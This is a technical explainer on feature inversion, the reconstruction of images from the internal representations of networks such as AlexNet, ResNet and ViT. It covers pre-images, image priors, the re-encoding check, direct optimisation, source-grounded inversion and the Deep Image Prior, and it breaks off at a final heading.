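# Feature inversion: reconstructing inputs from a neural network's representation, and what the reconstructions can and cannot show

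## What it means to invert a representation

Feature inversion is a technique for studying trained neural networks. A network turns an input, such as a photograph, into long lists of numbers. Feature inversion starts from one of those lists and produces inputs that would give the same numbers, so that a person can look at the results and judge what information about the photograph the list still contains. If a network represents a picture of a bird with 2,048 values, for example, nobody can tell by reading them whether they record the bird's colour or only that a bird is there.

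The answer matters beyond the network itself. Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) point out in *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* that trained vision networks now serve as components of larger systems, including image generators and models that combine vision with language. If the network has discarded a detail, a system that receives only its output has to guess that detail.

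### Encoders, layers and representations

A neural network computes in stages called layers. A typical layer forms weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers and applies a simple non-linear function to each sum; training sets the weights. The *encoder* f is the trained network under study. Its *representation* of an input x, also called its *features*, is the set of numbers h = f(x) that it computes at a chosen layer. One network therefore has a different representation of the same photograph at each layer.

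*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) introduced ResNet-50, an image classifier that shows how the numbers change with depth. Its input is a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each. The layers arrange their numbers on a grid that corresponds roughly to positions in the photograph. The grid becomes coarser from stage to stage, while the list of numbers at each position gets longer.

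| Point in ResNet-50 | Grid | Numbers per position | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input photograph | 224 × 224 | 3 | 150,528 |
| Second stage | 56 × 56 | 256 | 802,816 |
| Third stage | 28 × 28 | 512 | 401,408 |
| Fourth stage | 14 × 14 | 1,024 | 200,704 |
| Fifth stage | 7 × 7 | 2,048 | 100,352 |
| After averaging | none | 2,048 | 2,048 |

The 7 × 7 × 2,048 array is a *feature map*, which holds a separate list of 2,048 numbers for each of 49 positions. ResNet-50 then averages these lists over the positions to form a *pooled vector* of 2,048 numbers, from which the last layer computes a score for each of 1,000 classes. Because averaging ignores order, swapping the numbers at the top left of the feature map with those at the bottom right leaves the pooled vector unchanged. The pooled vector may still contain some information about layout, since the numbers at any one position depend on a large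 part of the photograph.

Studies of nominally the same network can therefore invert quite different representations. *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About* (Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent, 2021) inverts the pooled vector of a ResNet-50, while *FeatInv* (Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2025) mainly inverts the feature map, which has 49 times as many numbers.

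The size of a representation is only a rough guide to how much information it contains. Allakhverdov and colleagues give the example of a vision transformer, a type of network that processes an image as a grid of patches. Its features measure 14 × 14 × 768, which is 150,528 numbers, as many as in its 224 × 224 × 3 input. A perfect inverse is therefore conceivable but not guaranteed, because a layer could output the same value 150,528 times.

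### The pre-image

Take an input x₀ with representation f(x₀). The *pre-image* of that representation is the set of all inputs that share it:

{ x : f(x) = f(x₀) }

The original x₀ always belongs to the pre-image. If it is the only member, the representation determines the input completely. Otherwise, the differences between members are exactly what the encoder has discarded. An *invariance* is a change to the input that leaves the representation the same, so any two members of a pre-image differ by an invariance. In *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014) used the 1,000 numbers near the end of an image classifier to produce five visibly different pictures that were practically equivalent to the original for the network.

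Ordinary layers create such sets in two ways, the first of which is the weighted sum. A layer that multiplies its input x by a matrix W and has fewer outputs than inputs must have a *null space* containing non-zero changes n for which Wn = 0. Adding any of these changes to the input leaves the output the same, because W(x + n) = Wx.

Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting Neural Networks*, used this to make inputs for classifiers of handwritten digits. They started from the class probabilities they wanted and worked backwards one layer at a time, adding a random null-space vector at each layer. They then ran the finished image forwards to confirm the result. The images scored at least 0.9 for the intended digit. Those made from a one-layer network looked somewhat like digits, but those made from two-layer and six-layer networks looked like random noise. The six-layer network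 still classified 96.9% of its validation images correctly.

The other source is the non-linear function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. If the output is 3, the weighted sum was 3, but if the output is 0, the sum could have been zero or any negative number. Behrmann, Dittmer and colleagues (2018) count these constraints on the input in *Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks*. Each positive output gives an equation, while each zero gives only an inequality. In practice, the pre-image is a single point only when there are as many independent equations as there are numbers in the input.

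One test used a first layer of 3,500 units and digit images of 784 pixels. When an image produced at least 784 positive outputs, its pre-image contained only that image. With fewer than 723 positive outputs, the pre-image was unbounded. From 723 to 783, some pre-images were bounded and others were not.

The information lost this way can be important. In a smaller network, whose first layer had 100 units, Behrmann and colleagues altered an image of a "3" until it looked like a "6", and altered it again until it looked like a "4". All three images produced the same 100 numbers, so no later layer could separate them. An encoder whose output stays the same when the lighting changes has probably learned something useful, but one whose output is the same for a 3 and a 6 has a defect. Surveying its pre-images is one way to find that defect.

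Most searches in practice aim for a close match, because exact equality is too strict a standard. Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, define inversion as finding the input x that minimises a mismatch L(f(x), h) between its features and the target h. This definition also covers targets that no input would produce exactly. They added random noise to the features of 64 photographs and inverted the result. In the lower and middle layers of VGG19, a convolutional image classifier, inversion recovered the photographs almost intact, within 0.1 in correlation distance (one minus the correlation), even after noise had moved the features by 0.7 on the same scale. Features across a whole region of feature space can therefore invert to almost the same picture.

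A close match between features can reveal little about the input in some directions, even when an exact match would determine it. Behrmann and colleagues cite a network built to be exactly invertible up to its last layer. In principle it had no invariances up to that point, yet large changes to the input in many directions barely changed its features.

### A one-pixel example

Consider an encoder far smaller than any real one. Its input is a single pixel with red, green and blue values r, g and b, each between 0 and 1, and it keeps only the brightness:

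h = (r + g + b) / 3

Suppose h = 0.5. Every colour with r + g + b = 1.5 gives this value, including mid-grey (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), orange (1, 0.5, 0), azure (0, 0.5, 1) and violet (0.5, 0, 1). If each channel varies in steps of 0.1, there are 91 such colours. In the cube of all possible colours, the pre-image is a hexagonal slice through the middle, with grey at the centre and strong colours at the corners. The invariances are the changes that sum to zero, such as adding 0.2 to red and subtracting 0.2 from blue.

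Now suppose a program must display the pixel given only h = 0.5. It can show only one colour, so it needs a rule for choosing. If it chooses the colour with the smallest r² + g² + b² among those that give h = 0.5, it shows grey.

If instead it starts from a random colour and adjusts that colour step by step until the brightness is right, the answer depends on the starting colour. All three values affect h equally, so a search that follows the slope of the error changes them equally. Starting from the red (0.9, 0.2, 0.1), which has brightness 0.4, it adds 0.1 to each value and stops at (1.0, 0.3, 0.2), which is still red. Starting from the blue (0.1, 0.2, 0.9), it stops at (0.2, 0.3, 1.0), which is still blue.

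A third program might use a network trained to predict colour from brightness with the smallest average squared error. For a given brightness, the network's best prediction is the average colour of the training pixels with that brightness. If half of those pixels were orange and half azure, the program shows (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), a grey that none of the training pixels had.

All these colours give h = 0.5 exactly. The encoder fixed only the brightness, and the program supplied the hue, so it would be wrong to conclude from the red pixel that the encoder stores redness.

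Showing many fitting colours side by side makes that mistake harder, because the reader can see that the brightness stays constant while the hue varies. Bordes and colleagues treat what all their samples share as encoded and what differs greatly between them as lost. This works only if the method varies whatever the encoder doesn't record. Ten runs of the smallest-squares program would give ten identical greys, which would falsely suggest that the encoder records the absence of colour.

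### Natural pre-images and priors

For a photograph, the set of candidates is far larger, and much of it may look like the noise that Pattichis and colleagues produced. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, therefore restrict the search to the *natural pre-image*, the part of the pre-image that consists of realistic inputs. They reason that people apply these encoders to photographs, so how the encoders behave on other inputs matters comparatively little. Training also leaves that behaviour largely unspecified.

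Nobody has an exact definition of a realistic photograph, so methods use a stand-in called a *prior*, which is whatever leads a method to select some inputs over others that fit the representation equally well. Researchers were inverting networks by gradient-based search in the 1980s, and Mahendran and Vedaldi added the natural-image prior in 2014. A prior can be a formula, such as total variation, which penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. It can also come from the structure of an untrained network (the Deep Image Prior) or from training on a collection of photographs.

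A prior keeps out noise, but it also affects which realistic candidate is returned, and this can mislead. In the one-pixel example, a prior fitted to photographs of clear skies would turn h = 0.5 into blue. The blue would look right but carry no information about the encoder. *Deep Image Prior* (Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky, 2017) describes the trade-off: total variation is a weak but relatively unbiased prior, while a network trained to invert representations produces better-looking pictures that may reflect its training data.

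### The re-encoding check

Resemblance to the original image is a poor test of a reconstruction, because two images that look almost the same can have quite different features. *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (Asperti, 2026) gives an example from CLIP, an encoder trained on pairs of images and captions. The version that Asperti used describes an image with 768 features. Asperti changed four AI-generated paintings by less than 0.05 per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The changes were almost imperceptible, but they moved the paintings a long way along the main direction in which CLIP's features vary across a mixed set of human and AI-made paintings, in one case from 0.03 to 0.43.

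The *re-encoding check* avoids this by passing the reconstruction through the encoder and comparing the resulting representation with the target. Mahendran and Vedaldi measure the squared distance between the two, relative to the size of the target, and also check whether the classifier gives the reconstruction the same label as the original image. Neukirch and colleagues use cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. Bordes and colleagues check whether the original image's representation is closer to the reconstruction's than those of the other images in a set of 50,000.

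A reconstruction that fails the check isn't in the pre-image, and conclusions about the encoder drawn from it are unsafe. Passing doesn't show that a reconstruction is the original input, since all 91 colours in the one-pixel example pass perfectly. Shu (2026), in *From Preimage Search to Source-Grounded Feature Inversion*, found the same with real networks: searches from three random starting points matched the target features about equally well, but none of the results lined up closely with the source image. Shu treats this as a reason to abandon the search and use the original input's own path through the network as a guide. Mahendran and Vedaldi, however, want images that differ from the original but share its representation, because those images expose an invariance. Shu's method relies on the original input, so only the search can be used to study what someone could learn from the representation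 alone.

### Related techniques and the main families of method

Inversion is used to study what a whole representation keeps of a particular input. It is easy to confuse with activation maximisation, which searches for an input that makes one unit of a network respond as strongly as possible and does not need a particular photograph to start from.

Four families of method carry it out:

- **Optimise the input.** The method starts from noise and adjusts the pixels until their representation matches the target.
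- **Optimise an untrained generator.** The method adjusts the weights of a freshly initialised network until the image that it outputs has the target representation.
- **Train a decoder.** A second network learns from many pairs of representations and images to map the one to the other in a single pass.
- **Sample from a conditional generator.** A generative model, in recent work usually a diffusion model, takes the representation as a guide and produces a different candidate image each time it runs.

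## Optimising the input directly

The most direct way to invert a representation is to adjust an image's pixels until the encoder computes the target features from them. Mahendran and Vedaldi developed the form of this search that most later versions follow. The search needs the target features, the encoder and a formula for what images are generally like, but no second network.

### The search step by step

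Let h be the target features. Mahendran and Vedaldi look for the image x that minimises

E(x) = ‖f(σx) − h‖² / ‖h‖² + λ_α R_α(x) + λ_V R_V(x)

The first term is the mismatch between the candidate's features and the target. Dividing by ‖h‖² puts all layers on a similar scale, on which 0 is a perfect match. The constant σ is the average length of a natural image, treated as a vector of pixel values. With this scaling, x can have a length of about 1 while the encoder still receives pixel values in its usual range. The penalties R_α and R_V, weighted by λ_α and λ_V, form the prior.

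The search then runs as follows:

1. Fill the image with random noise.
2. Run it through the encoder up to the chosen layer and compute the mismatch.
3. Backpropagate the mismatch. Working from the chosen layer down to the pixels, the chain rule gives the amount by which the mismatch would change if each number changed slightly. Training uses the same calculation to adjust the network's weights, but here the weights stay fixed and only the pixels change.
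4. Add the slopes of the two penalties.
5. Move every pixel a small step downhill. Each step also includes 0.9 times the previous one, which evens out zigzags.
6. After a few hundred rounds, cut the step size tenfold, and continue in this way until the image settles.

E usually has many low points, so runs that start from different noise can end in different images. Mahendran and Vedaldi use this to obtain several members of the same pre-image.

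The procedure works for any representation whose gradient can be computed. Mahendran and Vedaldi also tried it on HOG, a hand-designed description of an image's edges that was in common use before deep learning. They rewrote HOG as a small convolutional network and inverted it with an average error of 28%. HOGgle, an earlier program trained to invert HOG, had an error of 66%.

### What the two penalties do

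The norm penalty keeps pixel values within a sensible range:

R_α(x) = Σ |x_i|^α, with α = 6

Here x_i is a pixel's value minus its value in the average image. With an exponent of 6, a pixel twice as far from the average receives 64 times the penalty, so the penalty barely affects ordinary values but strongly discourages extreme ones.

Total variation penalises differences between neighbouring pixels:

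R_V(x) = Σ ( (x_{i,j+1} − x_{i,j})² + (x_{i+1,j} − x_{i,j})² )^(β/2)

The sum runs over all rows i and columns j, and for a colour image the penalty adds up the three channels. The exponent β controls how heavily the penalty weighs sharp edges relative to gentle slopes. Suppose a single row of pixels has to rise from 0 to 10. With β = 1, ten steps of 1 and one jump of 10 both give a penalty of 10, so a gentle slope is penalised as much as a sharp edge. This seems well suited to photographs, which contain both.

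In practice, the total variation penalty with β = 1 produced isolated bright or dark spikes. Many encoders keep only some of the positions in a layer, so the target constrains the image at scattered points and leaves the areas between them free. In two dimensions, the image that satisfies such a target with the lowest penalty is mostly flat, with a sharp change around each point. With β = 2, ten steps of size 1 still add 10 to the penalty, but a single jump of size 10 adds 100. This removes the spikes, but the picture looks washed out because real edges are also penalised more heavily.

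### What came back from each layer

Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted every layer of a close copy of AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that started the wave of deep learning in computer vision. The copy was trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs from ImageNet, and they tested inversion on 100 others. They held the norm weight fixed and tried three weights for total variation, each ten times the last. The table gives the remaining feature error as a percentage of the average distance between the features of two test photographs. Bold marks the weight they judged best for each layer.

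| Layer | λ_V = 0.5 | λ_V = 5 | λ_V = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | **10.0** | 20.2 | 40.8 |
| Second convolution | **12.4** | 20.0 | 39.7 |
| Third convolution | 14.5 | **14.4** | 25.6 |
| Fourth convolution | 14.9 | **13.3** | 23.3 |
| Fifth convolution | 12.6 | 15.4 | **25.7** |
| First fully connected layer | 12.4 | 14.2 | **18.6** |
| Second fully connected layer | 12.8 | 15.4 | **17.1** |
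| Class scores | 5.3 | 5.9 | **8.5** |

Reconstructions from the first few layers were almost identical to the photograph. They remained faithful to it through all the convolutional layers but grew fuzzier with depth. They changed clearly at the fully connected layers, which have 4,096 numbers each and no grid of positions, where they contained parts like those in the photograph but rearranged. Reconstructions of a flamingo photograph from the deepest layers showed several flamingos, or pieces of them, at different places and sizes. Some of these elements were still recognisable in reconstructions from the 1,000 class scores. Even an abstract pattern that belonged to none of the classes kept some of its distinctive look.

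Reconstructions from the class scores have the lowest error, although they resemble the photograph least, because a thousand numbers are easier to match than a hundred thousand. The error therefore measures how well the search succeeded, not how much of the photograph the layer retains.

Mahendran and Vedaldi chose the weights partly by eye, since they wanted pictures that people could interpret. This complicates comparisons between layers, because the deeper layers received up to 100 times as much smoothing as the early ones, which may account for some of the growing fuzziness. The rearranged parts are harder to explain by smoothing, because the fifth convolution had the same smoothing weight as the fully connected layers and its pictures kept their layout.

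The same search can also be applied to part of a representation. AlexNet has two groups of channels that run separately through its early layers. Inverting each group alone showed that one mainly carried coarse colour and the other fine detail in brightness. Nothing in the network's design required this division. Inverting only the central 5 × 5 positions of a layer showed that they sometimes depended on a much smaller area of the photograph than the area connected to them.

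### Why matching features alone gives unnatural images

When Mahendran and Vedaldi greatly reduced the smoothing, the features still matched very accurately, but the images had "barely any resemblance to a natural image". Part of the reason is that the search rarely removes noise that the encoder ignores. For a single linear layer, f(x) = Wx, the slope of the squared mismatch is 2Wᵀ(Wx − h), and a step along it never changes the part of x in the null space of W. Any noise that the starting image had there remains in the final image, just as the one-pixel search kept its starting hue.

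In a deep network, the input directions that the network ignores differ from one image to the next, so optimisation does not preserve the noise exactly. But there are many such directions. ResNet-50 reduces 150,528 pixel values to a pooled vector of 2,048 numbers, so at any image at least 148,480 independent directions leave the vector unchanged to a first approximation.

Encoders can also be far too sensitive in other directions, so the search can match the target's features without making the image look like the target. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) took two unrelated photographs and adjusted the first until an ordinary ResNet-50 gave it nearly the same features as the second. The adjustment added only a faint pattern across the pixels, and the photograph still looked almost identical to the original. Penalising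 total variation helps with both problems, because noise and faint fine-grained patterns consist of differences between neighbouring pixels.

Pattichis and colleagues searched for such unnatural inputs using the layer-by-layer method, which adds null-space vectors on the way back, and a second method that works on any network. The second method starts from a random image and applies Levenberg–Marquardt, a standard equation-solving algorithm, for up to 30 rounds until the class probabilities reach the desired values. They applied it to two vision transformers that recognised handwritten digits with 95.7% and 99.8% accuracy. The resulting images looked like noise, yet each scored at least 0.9 for the intended digit and at most 0.1 for every other digit. The images from the more accurate network looked more random.

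The transformer results are more informative than the layer-by-layer ones. The layer-by-layer method deliberately adds random vectors, and adds more of them for a deeper network, so noisier images are expected there. With the transformers, the only noise came from the starting image, and the search did not need to remove it. The target was also only ten class probabilities, which constrain an image of 784 pixels very little. The experiment shows that a confident classification puts almost no limit on what an image looks like, but it does not show how noisy the pre-images of a richer intermediate layer would be.

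Direct optimisation is still used, at least as a baseline for new methods, with similar safeguards. In 2026, Shu ran a search for comparison that combined total variation with a penalty on large pixel values and randomly shifted the image by up to four pixels during optimisation. Random shifts penalise patterns that work only at one exact alignment. They make some images easier to reach than others, so they are part of the prior even though they do not appear in the formula. Onoo and colleagues repeated their experiments with plain pixel updates to check that their findings did not depend on the Deep Image Prior.

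### Encoders that need no image prior

Engstrom and colleagues argue that methods that add a prior, or that train a second network to do the inversion, give results that are "not fully faithful to the model". When a prior steers the search towards attractive images, it is hard to tell which features of the picture come from the encoder and which from the prior. They propose changing the encoder instead.

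Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the average classification error. Adversarial training reduces the worst error within a small distance of each image:

minimise over weights θ: average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L_θ(x + δ, y) ]

Here L_θ is the classification error for an image x with label y, and δ is a change to the pixels of total length at most ε. Each round of training uses an inner search for the δ that increases the error most, then trains the network on the changed image. Engstrom and colleagues used ε = 3, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and seven steps of inner search.

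They then inverted the 2,048 numbers just before the class scores of a ResNet-50 trained in this way. The search ran for 10,000 steps and minimised only the distance between the image's features and the target's. Whether it started from noise or from an unrelated photograph, it produced an image with the main visible features of the target, though not its exact details. It also worked for artificial patterns and for photographs of kinds of object absent from the training set.

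Adversarial training seems to do more than block the shortcut of moving the features far with tiny changes to the input. Engstrom and colleagues tested this by limiting how far the search could move from its starting photograph. With the ordinary network, the search matched the target's features without moving far, but with the adversarially trained network, a close match required changes much larger than the ε used in training. Close features therefore seem to require similar content well beyond the range that training directly enforced.

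This result is limited because it concerns an unusual encoder. Adversarial training reduced accuracy on ImageNet from 76.13% to 57.90%, and on an easier version with nine broad classes from 98.01% to 92.39%. A network that classifies so differently has presumably learned different features, and inverting it reveals little about the ordinary ResNet-50 that people use. The method also still relies on a prior, which has moved from the search into the encoder. Engstrom and colleagues describe adversarial training as a "human prior" because it forces the network to ignore small changes that people also ignore.

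Their objection still applies to ordinary encoders, but how much it matters depends on the question. A picture that leaves out the noise is misleading as a description of everything that gives the same features. The noise doesn't matter if the aim is to learn what the features reveal about photographs, and neither does the failure of an unaided search. For example, a disguised photograph of a dog may have features in an ordinary ResNet-50 that match those of a bird, while every undisguised photograph with those features still shows a bird.

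### Following the original input's path

Shu replaces the search with a method that uses the original input. The comparison used 16 photographs and ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. A search of 2,000 steps with total variation produced images whose features had a cosine similarity of 0.958 with the target. The pixels of these images, however, had a cosine similarity of only 0.035 with those of the original photographs, and 0.101 with one another across different starting points. Shu's method, *source-grounded inversion*, runs the original photograph through the network and then works back from the features to the pixels in one pass. Its images had a cosine similarity of 0.939 with the originals.

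The pass relies on two standard operations. Close to a given input, each stage of a network behaves like a matrix J, the Jacobian, whose entries measure how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. A *Jacobian-vector product* (JVP) multiplies J by a change in the inputs to predict the change in the outputs. A *vector-Jacobian product* (VJP) multiplies the transpose of J by a vector with one number per output, which carries those numbers back to the inputs. Backpropagation is a chain of VJPs.

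Passing a vector back through a stage with a vector-Jacobian product (VJP) is different from inverting the stage. If a stage doubles its input, an input of 3 becomes 6. The VJP of 6 is 12, whereas the inverse is 3. Over many stages, such distortions destroy the picture, and uncorrected VJPs on ResNet18 produced images whose cosine similarity to the photographs was 0.0002.

Shu therefore repairs the signal at chosen boundaries between stages, using two *Wiener maps*. A Wiener map is the linear map that predicts one set of numbers from another with the smallest average squared error. The first one, G, predicts the features H at a boundary from the VJP signal R that arrives there. Shu fits it on a calibration set, typically of 4,096 images, for which both are known:

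G = S_HR (S_RR + λI)⁻¹

S_HR is the average product of features and signals, S_RR is the average product of signals with themselves, and the small number λ keeps the calculation stable. In the doubling example, G would be very close to one quarter, which turns 12 back into 3. For image features, G treats each spatial frequency separately and can mix all the channels.

Because G is the same for every image while the Jacobians vary, its estimates contain errors, which the second map, D, partly corrects. The method sends G's estimate forward with a JVP, subtracts the result from the features at the next boundary, and carries the difference back with a VJP. D uses the returned difference to predict the error in the estimate. The corrected estimate is the starting point for the boundary below, and the process repeats down to the pixels. Over 1,024 photographs, D raised the average cosine with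 the original from 0.901 to 0.938 on ResNet18, and from 0.312 to 0.702 on the vision transformer ViT-B/32, where the Jacobians probably vary more.

Shu's controls rule out concluding from a cosine of 0.94 that the last feature map of ResNet18 still contains nearly the whole photograph. The first control replaced the target features with zeros. The output was exactly zero, as it must be, because neither map adds a constant. This excludes a stored template, but a copy of the photograph could still reach the output through the Jacobians.

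A second control tested that possibility by sending the features of photograph A back through the Jacobians of photograph B. On ResNet18, the output had a cosine similarity of 0.939 with B and 0.034 with A. The opposite swap gave 0.939 with A and 0.032 with B. Features from the wrong photograph produced as good a likeness as features from the right one. On ViT-B/32, the features had more influence, but the output still had a cosine similarity of 0.692 with the photograph that supplied the Jacobians and 0.016 with the other.

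The Jacobians can provide a likeness of the photograph because they depend on which ReLU units it turned on. ResNet18 has 802,816 of these units in its first layer alone, but its last feature map has only 25,088 numbers.

Shu makes this dependence part of the definition. In Shu's account, the input fixes the local path, the chosen features affect what travels along it, and resemblance to the photograph is not a measure of success. The choice of features does change the output. Outputs for different single channels had an average cosine similarity of 0.497 on ResNet18 and 0.230 on ViT-B/32. Shu also inverted each of the 49 patches of ViT-B/32 separately. The inverted patch contained 41.7% of the output's magnitude at layer 2 and 6.5% by layer 14, compared with the 2% that an even spread would give.

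Shu's method can suggest which parts of a known photograph a channel or patch is connected with. It needs the photograph to compute the Jacobians, so it cannot establish what someone could recover from the features alone, which is the question the search addresses.

The calibration images also contribute information to the reconstruction. With the encoder and its features unchanged, the average cosine similarity for ViT-B/32 was 0.129 with 512 calibration images, 0.702 with 4,096 and 0.724 with 8,192. A poor reconstruction may therefore mean only that the calibration set was too small.

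Shu also intervened in the network to connect the pictures with its decisions. For 16 bird photographs in each of three networks, Shu ranked channels by their estimated contribution to the predicted class and replaced the top ones with their average values. In all 48 combinations of network, depth and group size, this reduced the network's preference for its answer more than replacing matched random channels did. This is good evidence that the ranking finds channels that matter, but the pictures play no part in the intervention, so the result is no evidence that they show what those channels encode.

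The last experiment applies the method to GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. Shu inverted the output of the sixth attention layer at the last word of 16-token texts. This gives one vector per token position, and Shu measured each position's share of the vectors' total squared length. In 72 texts that ended in one of 12 ambiguous words, the words that settled the meaning had a share of 0.350, against 0.160 for matched random positions, a difference of 0.190 (95% interval 0.096 to 0.297).

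The advantage over simpler methods is less clear. On that difference, the full method improved on uncorrected VJPs by only 0.012, with an interval from −0.064 to 0.097, so there may be no improvement. A second test used sentences in which a nearby noun had the wrong grammatical number for the verb. The full method shifted weight from that noun towards the correct position by 0.046 compared with uncorrected VJPs, but G without D beat the full method by 0.031. Shu also chose the sixth layer because it gave the largest effect among six, and the intervals don't account for that choice.

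An intervention again had a clear effect. Removing the 32 highest-ranked channels reduced the margin between the model's top two next-token predictions by 0.567, while removing random channels changed it by about 0.0001. The swap control gave a similar result to the one for photographs. When Shu sent one text's features back through another text's Jacobians, the output had a cosine of 0.496 with the inverse of the text that supplied the Jacobians and 0.189 with the inverse of the text that supplied the features.

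## Using an untrained network as the prior

A search over pixels can leave noise in the image because only the penalties tie neighbouring pixels together. In the Deep Image Prior (DIP), Ulyanov and colleagues tie them together by having a separate convolutional network produce the image. The search starts from random network weights, with no earlier training on photographs, and adjusts those weights instead of the pixels to fit one target.

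### The procedure

Write the image as x = g_θ(z), where g is the generator, θ stands for its weights and z is an array of random numbers. Most image generators keep θ fixed after training and turn each new z into a new picture. DIP does the opposite, keeping z fixed and changing θ. The search minimises

‖f(g_θ(z)) − h‖²

with no penalty term. It runs as follows:

1. Choose a generator. The default is an "hourglass" with about two million weights. Its first half shrinks the grid of positions in stages, its second half enlarges the grid again, and *skip connections* carry numbers directly from one half to the other.
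2. Fill z with random numbers, 32 for each pixel position, and set θ to random values.
3. Run z through the generator to get an image, and run the image through the encoder to get its features.
4. Compute the mismatch with the target features and backpropagate it through the encoder, then on through the generator.
5. Move θ a small step downhill, leaving the encoder's weights and z alone.
6. Repeat from step 3, stop after a set number of steps and keep the last image.

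Stopping the search at a set point before it has finished is called *early stopping*. Ulyanov and colleagues developed DIP mainly for repairing damaged images, where the target is the damaged picture itself. In one example, they fitted a generator to a cartoon with blocks and halos caused by JPEG compression. After 2,400 steps, the output showed most of the cartoon without these defects, but by 50,000 steps it had reproduced them too.

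Features computed from a clean photograph contain no such damage, but stopping early may still help because the features do not fully determine the image. In *Understanding Untrained Deep Models for Inverse Problems*, Alkhouri, Bell and colleagues (2025) reconstructed a knee scan from a quarter of the usual MRI measurements. The image was best after 240 steps. By step 5,000, the generator had added false patterns in the null space, where changes to the image do not affect the measurements. Many changes to an image also leave an encoder's features unaffected, so a long inversion could add false patterns in the same way.

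### How two million weights can constrain an image

The generator has about ten weights for each of the 196,608 values in a 256 × 256 image with three colour channels, so it can reproduce almost any image, including pure noise. The constraint comes from the search, which starts at random weights and takes a limited number of small steps. It therefore reaches only images that the generator can produce with weights fairly close to the starting ones.

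Ulyanov and colleagues tested which images the generator fits quickly by fitting it to four targets: a photograph, the same photograph with added noise, the same photograph with its pixels scrambled, and white noise. The error fell much faster for the first two than for the last two. The scrambled photograph has the same pixel values as the original, so the difference in speed between them must come from how the pixels are arranged.

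*Theoretical Perspectives on Deep Learning Methods in Inverse Problems* (Scarlett, Heckel and colleagues, 2022) reports that a simpler generator, the deep decoder, needed about 300 steps to fit a photograph and about 3,000 to fit noise. Given a noisy photograph, it fits the photograph first, so stopping at about 300 steps removes most of the noise.

A small enough generator constrains the image however long the search runs. Scarlett and colleagues report that a deep decoder with one-thirtieth as many weights as the image has pixel values can still represent a photograph with little loss of quality. A generator of that size can reproduce only a few per cent of the energy in random noise. But generators with more weights than the image has pixel values often give better pictures, so early stopping remains common.

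### Why smooth structure comes first

Any image is a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves carry broad, gradual changes in brightness, and high-frequency waves carry fine detail. Most of a photograph's energy is in the low frequencies, whereas white noise has equal energy at all frequencies. A generator that fits low frequencies first will therefore fit photographs before noise.

Chakrabarty and Maji (2019), in *The Spectral Bias of the Deep Image Prior*, fitted a convolutional generator to a one-dimensional signal made of two sine waves, one with 5 cycles and the other with 50. The generator matched the slow wave after 45 steps and the fast one after 151. When they replaced the convolutions with fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input, the errors in the two waves fell at the same rate.

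The difference affected how well the networks removed noise from photographs. Denoising is usually measured by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), where a gain of 10 decibels means a tenfold drop in squared error. The convolutional generator averaged 27.47 decibels over nine images, and the better of two fully connected generators averaged 20.54. A network with no convolutions that computed each pixel's colour from its coordinates reached 27.58. This network also fits low frequencies first, so fitting them first seems to matter more than using convolutions.

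Heckel and Soltanolkotabi (2019), in *Denoising and Regularization via Exploiting the Structural Bias of Convolutional Generators*, proved a version of this for a simple two-layer generator. After t steps of size η, the fraction of the original error that remains in wave i is approximately

(1 − ησ_i²)^t

The number σ_i depends on the generator's filter, and for common filters it is large for low frequencies and small for high ones. Suppose ησ² is 0.1 for a broad wave and 0.001 for a fine one. After 50 steps, 0.5% of the error remains in the broad wave and 95% in the fine one. After 5,000 steps, less than 1% remains in either. Stopping at step 50 leaves out most of the fine wave, whether it came from noise or from an animal's fur.

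Heckel and Soltanolkotabi trace the effect to *upsampling*, which enlarges a coarse grid by interpolating between neighbouring positions. This interpolation smooths the result and stays fixed during the search. A generator whose filters were all adjustable fitted an image only slightly faster than it fitted noise, and this advantage disappeared as the generator grew.

The same mathematics explains what DIP does to the parts of an image that an encoder ignores. With a linear encoder f(x) = Wx, a pixel search leaves the null space of W untouched. In the analysis that Alkhouri and colleagues present, a step with a generator becomes

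x_{t+1} = x_t + η K Wᵀ(h − Wx_t), with K = JJᵀ

Here J contains the derivatives of the image's pixels with respect to the generator's weights. Without K, this would be a step of the pixel search. Multiplying by K strengthens the smooth part of each correction, weakens the fine part, and spreads the correction into the null space. DIP therefore fills in what the encoder does not record by smoothly extending what it does record. This replaces the noise with something more natural, but some of the picture then does not come from the features.

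The smooth continuation is correct under ideal conditions. Scarlett and colleagues describe a theorem that applies when an image contains only the m/3 lowest-frequency waves and the m measurements of it are exact and random. A wide two-layer generator then recovers the image almost perfectly, even without early stopping. The theorem offers little assurance for feature inversion, because photographs contain fine detail and encoders do not measure at random.

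These proofs also assume generators so wide that K hardly changes during the search. Tachella, Tang and Davies (2020), in *The Neural Tangent Link Between CNN Denoisers and Non-Local Filters*, found that this assumption leaves out much of what makes DIP work. They removed noise from photographs with an hourglass generator, using either plain gradient descent or Adam, an optimiser that scales each weight's step according to that weight's recent gradients. Plain gradient descent reached 16.5 decibels, while Adam reached 28.3, with about one fifteenth of the squared error.

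Their explanation is that K stays fixed under plain gradient descent. Since the generator's input is noise, K contains no information about the target and acts as a crude blur. Under Adam, the equivalent of K changes during the search and comes to link similar patches of the target image. Repeated patterns can then reinforce one another, and edges stay sharp. The prior in DIP therefore comes from both the generator and the optimiser.

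### Inverting AlexNet, and the claim to be unbiased

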